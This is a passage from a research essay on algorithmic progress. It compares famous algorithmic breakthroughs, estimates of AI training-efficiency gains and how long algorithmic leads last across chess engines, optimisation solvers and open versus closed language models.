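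The 9/4 result is also an extreme example of how much the size of a jump depends on the measure. From 1990 to August 2026, the bound on ω fell by about 0.0001 a year. OpenAI's two upper bounds together lowered it by 0.12, equal to about a thousand years of progress at that rate, or about 16 years at the average rate since 1969. At n = 1,000, even ignoring constant factors, this reduction would save only a factor of 2.3, equal to about two and a half years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years, and it has not yet shortened any actual running times.

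### The ellipsoid method

The simplex method for linear programming takes exponentially many steps in the worst case, so theorists wanted a method whose number of steps never grew faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

In 1979, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. The method starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) large enough to contain a solution and tests the point at its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, every solution must lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The method discards the other half, draws a new ellipsoid around the remaining half and repeats the test.

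The discovery made the front page of the *New York Times*, and some newspapers wrongly suggested that it would also solve much harder problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route. In practice, the ellipsoid method was far too slow. Each step shrinks the ellipsoid's area by 23 percent in a problem with two variables, but shrinks its volume by only about 0.05 percent in a problem with 1,000. At that rate, making the ellipsoid ten times narrower in every direction takes about 4.6 million steps, each of which updates a table with a million entries. The simplex method's bad cases almost never come up, but in the basic ellipsoid method the ellipsoid shrinks at the same slow rate on every problem of a given size.

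### Karmarkar's interior-point method

In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar of AT&T Bell Laboratories announced an interior-point method that repeatedly rescales the problem to keep the current point away from the boundary, which leaves room for long steps. In the worst case, its number of operations grows like n^3.5, compared with n^6 for the ellipsoid method. At n = 1,000, these formulas differ by a factor of about 30 million.

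That comparison hardly mattered to users, who relied on the simplex method. The claim that Karmarkar's method was 50 times as fast as simplex caught their attention. Outsiders could not easily check this, because AT&T kept the details of its program secret. In 1986 Philip Gill and four colleagues showed that the method was closely related to barrier methods from the 1960s. Their version was faster than a simplex program on some test problems and slower on others. In 1988 AT&T began selling KORBX, a combined hardware and software system, for up to $8.9 million.

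Karmarkar's approach became useful after several years of engineering. Each step requires solving a large system of equations, so programmers had to find efficient ways to exploit the many zeros in it. They also replaced his original version with others that needed fewer steps, typically a few dozen even on very large problems. By the early 1990s, these programs were faster than simplex on many large models.

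By then the simplex method had also improved, partly in response to the competition, and neither method replaced the other. The simplex method became roughly 100 times faster on Bixby's airline model, twice the speedup claimed for Karmarkar's method, although the simplex method's worst case did not improve.

Karmarkar's theoretical result led to a large practical gain, but the gain arrived gradually. There was no 50-fold jump in 1984, and the first tests, which gave mixed results, did not show how useful the method would become.

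### Maximum flow

A maximum-flow problem asks how much can pass through a network from one point to another, such as how much freight a railway can carry when each line has a limited capacity. In 2022 Li Chen, Rasmus Kyng and four colleagues found an algorithm that solves it in almost-linear time, which means m^(1+o(1)) steps, where m is the number of connections and o(1) shrinks towards zero as m grows. Since just reading the network takes m steps, the exponent can hardly be reduced further.

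The algorithm descends from Karmarkar's. It improves the flow in many interior-point steps, each of which reroutes some of the flow around a cycle in the network. An elaborate data structure finds a good cycle quickly, without searching the whole network every time.

The o(1) term can add a very large factor to the running time. Suppose, for illustration, that the algorithm takes m × 2^((log₂ m)^(7/8)) steps, where m is the number of connections in the network. For a million connections, the second factor is about 13,000. Older methods guaranteed roughly m^1.5 steps on sparse networks, so the corresponding factor is only 1,000. The new algorithm would be faster only on networks with more than 2^256 connections.

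As of 2024, the inventors knew of no complete implementation of their maximum-flow algorithm. Nithin Kavi programmed several important parts that year and left placeholders for the others. Such waits are not unusual. For example, the RSA forgery method of 2007 had no public implementation until 2026. Demand for a new maximum-flow program is also lower than the theory suggests, because established programs usually run much faster on real networks than their worst-case guarantees imply.

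### The fast Fourier transform

A Fourier transform takes n measurements of a signal, such as the air pressure at successive moments, and calculates how strongly each of n frequencies is present. The direct method combines every measurement with every frequency, which takes about n² operations.

James Cooley and John Tukey published a much faster method in 1965. It splits the measurements into even-numbered and odd-numbered ones and transforms each half. Each result from the two halves helps to calculate two of the final frequencies, so combining them takes only about n operations. The method keeps splitting the halves in the same way until only single measurements remain. This takes log₂ n rounds, so the total is about n log₂ n operations. For eight measurements, this is 24 operations instead of 64.

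Cooley and Tukey's paper already included timings from an IBM 7094 computer. Transforming 8,192 numbers took about eight seconds. The direct method needs about 630 times as many operations, so at the same speed it would have taken some 80 minutes. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have needed nearly 19 years to bring the same gain. The gain was smaller for the few people who already knew a similar method. Carl Friedrich Gauss had used one in 1805, and two physicists had published another in 1942.

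This breakthrough brought practical gains right away because it had almost no overhead. The fast method uses the same multiplications and additions as the direct one, and needs fewer of them even for small n. It also lowered the exponent of n by nearly 1, while the laser method's refinements after 1990 lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication by less than 0.01. Engineers and scientists were already transforming long series of measurements, so they could use the new method immediately.

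### A survey of 113 problems

These four cases are all famous, so we can't tell from them how often a theoretical advance is large or practical. Sherry and Thompson's survey is more systematic. It includes any problem that at least one of their 57 textbooks treated as important. For instance, it covers 18 algorithms for sorting by comparison.

The survey counts a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowers the worst-case growth rate, and many don't. The average family has eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm. The largest gains came from new algorithms that avoided exponential growth. For example, the obvious way to arrange a search tree so that the most popular items are quickest to find takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n³, and two other researchers reduced it to n log n in the same year.

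The comparison with hardware depends on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Progress in the median algorithm family overtakes hardware progress only at a problem size of about 1.06 trillion. Algorithmic progress has also slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34 percent of the families known by then. Some algorithms have reached their theoretical limit, as the exponent for matrix multiplication now has. Sherry and Thompson also suggest that the remaining improvements may be harder to find, or that researchers may have turned to approximate methods.

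Galactic algorithms are unusual. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full number of steps, including constant factors, for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families. The improvements were almost the same size as when they ignored the constants. They could not do this for the other families, which may include more of the complicated algorithms with large constants.

Running time depends on more than the number of steps, even when every step is counted. Worst-case counts also make progress look more sudden than it was for users. By this measure, Khachiyan's method improved the running time from exponential to polynomial, although it was slower than simplex on real problems. The same measure would show no progress from the 100-fold speedup on Bixby's airline model.

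## Training efficiency in machine learning

According to most recent estimates, the computation needed to train an AI model to a fixed level of performance falls several-fold every year, which is faster than most measured progress in solvers and chess engines. But the uncertainty intervals are very wide, and much of the gain exists only for models trained with a lot of computation.

To train a neural network, a program shows it examples and adjusts its parameters, which are numbers inside the network, to reduce its errors. Researchers count the arithmetic operations this takes because the count doesn't depend on the machine. They measure training efficiency by comparing how many operations models from different years need to reach the same level of performance.

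### The first estimates

Hernandez and Brown trained later neural networks to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in the field, and recorded how much computation each needed. On ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1 percent of the time. To match this score, GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet, MobileNet (2017) 11 times less, an improved ShuffleNet (2018) 25 times less and EfficientNet (2019) 44 times less. The computation required halved about every 16 months. Moore's law at its original rate would have brought an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

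The 44-fold gain depends partly on when AlexNet's designers stopped training. Their network had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and the measured gain would have been 30-fold if they had stopped there. The performance level that networks must reach matters even more. An old network can reach an easy level with some extra computation but may never reach a hard one, so a harder level makes algorithmic progress look faster. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the choice of level could change Hernandez and Brown's rate about tenfold.

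Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a formula to a large set of published vision models. It predicts a model's accuracy from its training computation, the amount of data and the year of publication. They found that a one-year later publication date raised accuracy about as much as 2.5 times the computation would. Algorithms therefore became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months. The 95 percent confidence interval for this halving time was four to 25 months, equivalent to yearly efficiency gains of eightfold to 1.4-fold.

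*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, applies the same approach to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The computation needed for a given quality of prediction halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, the central figure implies a gain of about 20,000-fold, while the ends of the interval imply about 340-fold and 100 million-fold. Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho uses updated data and gives a wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold per year around an unchanged estimate of about threefold.

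Ho also describes an objection by the researcher Parker Whitfill. The formula assumes that all models released at the same time use equally good software, but some developers have better algorithms and data than others, and those with the most computation may also have the best software. Whitfill calculated that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

### Removing one improvement at a time

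Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes had produced such large gains. They ran ablation experiments, in which researchers replace one part of a system with an older version and measure how much worse the system performs. They used a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters), the type of network behind modern language models.

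Most of the changes had minor effects. A better way of keeping the network's internal values in a stable range reduced the required computation 1.87-fold. A newer method of encoding word positions reduced it 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function, which transforms the values between layers, reduced it 1.17-fold. Different schedules for how strongly to adjust the parameters during training made a difference of less than 5 percent.

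The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a Transformer with four older parts. If the separate effects multiplied, it would have needed 3.55 times as much computation, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They suspect that old parts work better with one another than with new ones, so replacing them one by one exaggerates the value of each improvement.

They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. At this small scale, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer. Published estimates suggest further gains of about threefold from better data, 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into pieces, and twofold from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. The four gains multiply to 76, while Ho and colleagues' figure for roughly the same period was 22,000.

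### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing efficiency gain when they trained two designs, the LSTM and the Transformer, at a range of sizes. An LSTM processes a text in order and keeps a running summary of it, while a Transformer can use all the earlier words directly. Both improved with more computation, but the Transformer improved faster.

The relevant measure is the loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next word. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues set this part at 1.9 and fitted curves to the rest, the excess loss, for C training operations:

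- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- modern Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

With 5 × 10^13 operations, the Transformer has an excess loss of 4.59 according to the second formula. According to the first, an LSTM needs about 10^14 operations to match that, so the Transformer saves a factor of 2. With 5 × 10^21 operations, the Transformer's excess loss is 0.83, and an LSTM would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to match it, so the saving is a factor of about 2,500. The saving grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation.

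The second change whose benefit grew with scale was compute-optimal scaling, a better way of dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a developer with ten times the computation can use a larger model, more text or both. A rule published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 implied making the model 5.4 times as large and using 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that a more even split worked better, with a model about 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model Hoffmann's team trained with it.

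Extrapolating to a typical large training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7 and everything else they measured for 2.6. Measured in doublings, the first two account for 88 percent of the gain. Ho and colleagues' figure for the total gain is only 6.5 times as large as this estimate, which is equivalent to 2.1-fold per year. For a run of 10^16 operations, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than Moore's law would bring in a decade.

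Ho points out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the estimate for large models assumes the trend continues for about five more orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues held the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed and varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers.

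These curves come close to the pair of matches that Christiano wanted for chess engines. The new design saves a factor of 7.9 at small scale, which would be general improvement, and a factor of about 3,360 at large scale. Adaptation to bigger computers would account for the remaining factor of 425.

The measured rate also depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept training larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without inventing anything new, the models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63 percent a year. The advantage over ordinary Transformers would stay at a factor of two, which would count as no progress.

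Even the factor of two may not be constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grew with computation. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Some other improvements help less as computation grows. Filtering out poor text helps small models, but one study found that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all.

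### Tests on small models

Two tests from 2026 measured progress at small scale more directly. One uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Everyone uses the same text and eight GPUs of the same type, so the competition resembles a same-machine test of solvers. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates from the competition's records that efficiency has improved about 1.6-fold per year since GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In the track for medium-sized models, most records beat the previous one by a modest factor. Some entries use tricks that work only at one size, so the rate may overstate progress that carries over to other models.

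The speedrun keeps the data fixed, but Patel and Han (2026) also varied the data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations, better data reduced the required computation 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

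Multiplying these factors would give 44, but the newest recipe and data together improved on the oldest pair by only 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over six years. The separate gains overlap, as they did in the ablation experiments. The tests also favour certain kinds of data, because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions about ordinary prose. One broader collection, which included computer code and legal opinions, did worse than a much smaller set of web pages. Patel and Han add that better recipes also made very large training runs possible, a major benefit that their method misses.

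### Estimates for the largest models

Researchers who study frontier models usually find faster progress. Measuring it is difficult because benchmarks become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to place models on a single scale even if they were never evaluated on the same benchmarks. Whitfill and two colleagues made another statistical estimate in 2025.

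A simpler method is to choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with the least computation so far and draw a line through them. Aaron Scher did this at many levels for MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The figure in the title is a weighted average, while the median was 16-fold per year and Scher's overall guess was 20-fold. Such lines often rest on a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

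The table includes figures that Ho collected in February 2026, along with his own best guess. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is all later training, such as practice at solving problems.

| Estimate | Coverage | Gain per year | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (updated interval) | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
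| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The last two are 80 percent intervals, and the others are 95 percent intervals. Ho warned that his guess might change from day to day, and that developers publish too little about post-training to establish a trend.

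Part of the gap between these rates and the results of the small-scale tests may come from how researchers count computation. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3 percent of the training computation. That 3 percent excludes the computation used to train BERT, which DistilBERT could not exist without. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which inflates measured progress if the gains don't carry over to other tasks.

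*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates developers from one another and gives a much lower figure for shared progress. It attributes a 7.5-fold gain to methods available across the industry, during a period when computation at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. Differences between developers' own technologies changed the computation needed for a given capability by up to 61-fold. A trend line through the most efficient developer at each moment can therefore mix progress over time with differences between companies.

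### Reasoning and the cost of using models

OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first reasoning model, a type that learns through post-training to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much pretraining computation would have brought the same improvement. Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating computation to scores for earlier OpenAI models, then read off the amount of computation at which the curve reached o1's score. On difficult science questions, matching o1 would have taken about nine times the pretraining computation of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

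Across several models and benchmarks, the central estimate of the gain was about tenfold, with a range from one to 100. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the training computation. But Ho and Berg's comparison of two Claude models suggests that only about half of the gain, measured in doublings, came from training, and the other half from letting the model think for longer, which made its output 10 to 20 times as long. Some of the computation saved in training is therefore used whenever someone runs the model. Gains were large in mathematics but almost absent on about a tenth of the benchmarks.

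The price of using a model to reach a fixed benchmark score has also fallen, by five- to tenfold per year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). To isolate the contribution of algorithms, the paper looks only at open models, which many companies can compete to offer, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline is about threefold per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this is close to Ho and colleagues' rate for pretraining, but that the estimate relies on two benchmarks and a small number of open models over a short period.

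### Whether any single advance was a jump

The Transformer is the strongest candidate for a discontinuity in training efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that it reduced the required computation 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At one doubling every 8.4 months, the central estimate equals two years of progress and the upper end nearly four, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts uses as its threshold for a discontinuity. Hernandez and Brown's figures for machine translation support a similar conclusion. The Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less computation, but needed only nine times less than a system from the previous year.

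However, the 8.4-month trend already includes the Transformer, and AI Impacts' method requires the trend before it. Ho and colleagues tried to estimate progress without Transformers, but the result was too noisy to use. If earlier progress had been as slow as the 2.6-fold gain over 11 years that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to changes independent of scale, a 7.2-fold gain would equal about 23 years of progress. That baseline is probably too slow because it leaves out better data, and several of the changes it includes came after the Transformer. The Transformer may have been a substantial discontinuity, but the earlier trend is not clear enough to call the discontinuity robust.

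Yearly gains in training efficiency look steadier than the pace of invention behind them. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress differed markedly before and after the start of 2017, but only slightly when they split the data at other years. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. But the Transformer's advantage grew as developers trained larger models, so one idea could produce years of apparently steady gains.

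Compute-optimal scaling was a smaller advance. Ho and colleagues estimate that it made training two to four times more efficient for the largest models of the time, equivalent to less than a year and a half of progress. Forethought estimates a gain of tenfold or more at frontier scale, which would still be equivalent to only a little over two years of progress.

The tenfold gain from reasoning training equals about two years of progress if training efficiency improves threefold per year, or one year at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold per year. Even a 100-fold gain, the top of the estimated range, equals only about four years at the slower rate. Results on mathematics benchmarks broke visibly from the earlier trend, but reasoning training did not advance training efficiency by ten years, and rivals had comparable models within months.

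### Comparison with solvers and chess engines

The table converts some of the measured rates into the time algorithms took to double efficiency.

| Software | Basis of comparison | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | Running time on one machine | About 6 years |
| MILP, 2001–2020 | Running time on one machine | About 3½ years |
| SAT solvers, 2007–2011 | Best times in competitions | 3 years 4 months |
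| Stockfish, 2013–2021 | Computation for equal strength | 19 months |
| Small language models, 2019–2026 | Operations to reach a fixed loss | About 17 months |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Operations to match AlexNet | 16 months |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | Statistical estimate | 8.4 months |
| Frontier language models, early 2026 | Epoch AI's best guess | About 4 months |

In studies where researchers retrained models or used competition records, machine learning improved about as fast as Stockfish. The much faster rates at the bottom come from methods that infer progress from published models, and they include gains from larger scale, better data or post-training. Bixby's chain of MILP comparisons gives a doubling every 13 months, which would also rank among the faster rates.

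The comparison between solvers and machine learning is rough. Solver tests measure the time needed to run a finished program, while training efficiency measures the computation needed to create one. Even years of computing time used to tune a solver would not count against its score. Better training data also counts as algorithmic progress in machine learning, but solvers and chess engines have no equivalent, except for recent chess engines that use neural networks.

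Studies also differ in how they count older methods' failures in their averages. Koch and colleagues left out problems that only the new solvers could finish, which made progress in MILP look slower. Gundlach and colleagues instead included such a case by extrapolating how much computation an LSTM would need to match a large Transformer, though nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale.

Finally, the rates do not measure the effort behind them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that staff numbers at AI laboratories have grown by about 140 percent a year since ChatGPT's release in 2022, whereas a few small teams wrote most of the leading solvers and chess engines.

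## How long an algorithmic lead lasts

When one group found a much better method, rivals usually took between four months and a little over two years to match its results. They often understood the idea early and spent most of that time finding the computing power, data or engineering effort to use it.

An algorithmic lead is the time between one group having a method and a rival matching its results. Grace's worry that one lucky group could stay ahead depends on how long such leads last. A large jump in performance doesn't necessarily bring a long lead. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero may have been worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but rivals could copy the new method instead of waiting for the old ones to improve. Within seven months of DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, Facebook had a program that beat top professionals.

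### How methods spread

Publication can spread an idea almost at once. Rousseau's factoring theorem, for example, used a technique that others had posted less than a day earlier. Open code saves rivals the work of programming the method, and people who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them. If a company sells a program but keeps the source code secret, outsiders can try to reconstruct the code from the program. In AI, a rival can train a model on the outputs of the leader's model.

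Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes two more ways rivals catch up. Researchers gossip, and once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others put more effort into the same problem. Rivals sometimes also make the same discovery independently, as two groups did in 2013 with the new attacks on discrete logarithms.

Epoch AI points out that even a rival that instantly understood a new AI method would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. Rivals also have to find out which details matter. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated that work for them.

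### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind described AlphaZero, its self-taught chess program, in a paper on 5 December 2017, but released neither the program nor the trained network. Five weeks later, volunteers announced Leela Chess Zero, which adapted an existing copy of AlphaGo Zero to chess.

Matching AlphaZero's strength took much longer. According to DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess, shogi and Go*, the program trained on chess for about nine hours. But it generated its games on 5,000 specialised chips, so a single chip would have needed about five years to do the same work. The volunteers relied on donated machines. Silver (2018), in *Leela Chess Zero*, put their engine's rating at 2,700 on good hardware after about two months. In a tournament that spring, it won one of its 28 games, and that was because its opponent crashed.

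Leela was competitive with the strongest engines by September 2018, and in May 2019 it beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. According to *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021), it passed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020. The lag was therefore five weeks for a first version of the method and more than two years for the same strength. Missing information caused some of the delay. In December 2018, DeepMind published a fuller paper with more details of the design and training, and when the volunteers adopted them, Leela became stronger and its training more efficient.

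The computation would have cost roughly $2.4 million at 2018 cloud prices. Leela Chess Zero (2018) told volunteers that $300 of cloud credit would rent one GPU for about 21 days and generate about 315,000 training games, and by June 2025 the project had played more than 2.5 billion games. The real cost could be quite different, since the networks grew and chips became cheaper.

Go is an even clearer example of how a lack of computing power can delay a rival that already has the method. Leela Zero, the project that Leela Chess Zero grew out of, published what it called a fairly faithful copy of AlphaGo Zero's program, but warned that recreating the trained network would take about 1,700 years on an ordinary computer. It based this estimate on 29 million games of about 200 moves each, at 9.3 seconds per move.

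*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a paper from the trading firm Jane Street, reports that Facebook trained its program, ELF OpenGo, on 2,000 GPUs for more than a week, while Leela Zero's volunteers needed over a year to reach the top level. A Jane Street employee then found techniques that reached at least strong professional level with up to about five times less computation than Leela Zero. The computation needed to catch up therefore fell over time.

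### Chess engines that borrowed from one another

NNUE, a small neural network used in game engines, was slow to spread from shogi to chess even though nobody kept it secret. Yu Nasu introduced it for shogi programs in April 2018. In 2019 another Japanese programmer, Hisayori Noda, built it into a version of the chess engine Stockfish, but few chess programmers took notice until spring 2020. Stockfish's developers added it to the official program in August 2020, 27 months after Nasu introduced it. The delay was probably because shogi and chess programmers had little contact. NNUE then spread much faster within chess, and the commercial engine Komodo had a version with it by November 2020.

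NNUE also helped Stockfish keep Leela Chess Zero in second place. Leela won the championship final again in early 2020, but Stockfish regained the title that summer and, with NNUE, defended it in October by 54.5 to 45.5. Leela has not won the final since. Both teams had declared a commitment to open data, and in 2021 the Leela team described an attempt to train an NNUE network on Leela's own games. An advance by either team could therefore soon help the other.

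Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, kept its source code secret. Version 3, released in August 2008, accounted for the software part of that year's jump in chess ratings. In May 2009 anonymous programmers published the source code of IPPOLIT, an engine of similar strength. Rajlich said they had reconstructed it from Rybka. Secrecy had protected most of Rybka's advantage for only about nine months. Robert Houdart's engine Houdini, which drew on IPPOLIT and its relatives, overtook Rybka by the end of 2010. Rybka may itself have borrowed from open code. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association disqualified it for copying from two other engines, although some programmers dispute the verdict.

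### Solvers built on shared code and experience

SAT developers openly build on one another's code. Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson released MiniSat in 2003 as a short, readable solver that others could extend. It included the main ideas of Chaff, released two years earlier. Glucose began as a modified MiniSat, and for several years the SAT Competition had a separate track for small changes to MiniSat's code. Kissat won the main track in 2020, and a different team won in 2021 with a modified version of it. Because entrants publish their source code, a winner's lead may last only until the next competition.

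In commercial optimisation software, algorithmic knowledge spread mainly through people. Huang and colleagues report that Zonghao Gu, Edward Rothberg and Robert Bixby founded Gurobi in 2008 and released version 1.0 the following year. In public benchmarks, it was roughly as fast as CPLEX 11.0, the 2007 version of a program sold since 1988. The founders could move so quickly because all three had worked on CPLEX. They didn't have its source code, but they knew which of the many published ideas were worth programming.

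The Chinese solvers show how quickly well-funded newcomers can catch up in a mature field. COPT appeared in May 2019, Alibaba's MindOpt in 2020 and Huawei's OptVerse in 2021, and each took first place in Hans Mittelmann's linear programming benchmark on its initial release. Catching up in mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) took longer. COPT could not handle whole-number variables until May 2021, but COPT, OptVerse and Huawei's newer TAYLOR hold the top three places in the latest MILP results that Huang and colleagues report.

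These rankings don't prove that the newcomers overtook the older companies, because CPLEX and Xpress left Mittelmann's comparisons in 2018 and Gurobi withdrew in 2024. Two of the survey's five authors have also worked on COPT or MindOpt. But the newcomers' early first places in linear programming, when Gurobi still took part, suggest that decades of extra development had left the older companies with only a small lead in speed.

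### Reproducing OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It didn't publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, with its parameters and a paper on its training. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the lag as 130 days, which is the time between the two releases.

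R1 also seems to have needed less computation than o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many. Several other laboratories also followed within months. OpenAI had revealed that this kind of training worked, which was very useful to know.

R1 then made further copying easy, because anyone could train a smaller model on its answers. Epoch AI estimates that this takes around four billion tokens of text, which is tiny compared with ordinary training. Training on a stronger model's outputs evidently passes on some skills much better than others. A model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97.3 percent, but only 62.1 percent on difficult science questions, against R1's 71.5 percent. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 percent in mathematics and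 33.8 percent in science.

Nathan Lambert observed that many Chinese companies took only six months to come close to the best open models, and that some of them started only after DeepSeek's success (quoted in Willison, 2025). One explanation, relayed in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, is that DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and the others only have to improve it through later training.

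### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide a continuing measure of how quickly others catch up with the leading companies. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a general index to when the open model's parameters were released. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

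At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* had predicted that open models would reach the frontier on 3 December.

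Open-weight models trail the frontier by more in cybersecurity than on Epoch AI's general index, where the lag averaged four months in early 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months from the scores of GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI (Z.ai). That lag may be shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

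The measured lead depends heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Raschka's 71 days for Llama 3.1 are counted from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, using different benchmarks, found that open models first matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release.

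### Why matching a result is different from having the method

A group can know a method and still lack the result, as Leela Zero's developers did when they had the program but not the trained network. In AI, the best-funded companies have about ten times as much computation as many of their rivals. If such a rival knew everything the leader knows, and training efficiency improved threefold a year, the rival would need about two years to match the leader's current model on a constant budget. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would need one year.

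The measured gaps are shorter than that, and training on the leader's outputs may be one reason. Epoch AI thinks this could reduce the computation needed several-fold. A threefold reduction would shorten the lag in this example from a year to about six months.

A rival can also match a result without having the method. Developers who train a model on another model's answers may get nearly the same scores without knowing how to produce the original. A rival may also match the leader only in certain areas. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes part of the Chinese companies' success to their narrower focus, noting that Zhipu AI's main models have not handled images.

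Measuring from release dates also understates the lag. According to ChinaTalk's *What It Takes to Compete in AI*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but OpenAI did not release it until March 2023. A rival that matched GPT-4 a year after its release was about 19 months behind OpenAI. Current comparisons have the same problem because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached today's public scores earlier with private models.

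### Whether secrecy can make leads longer

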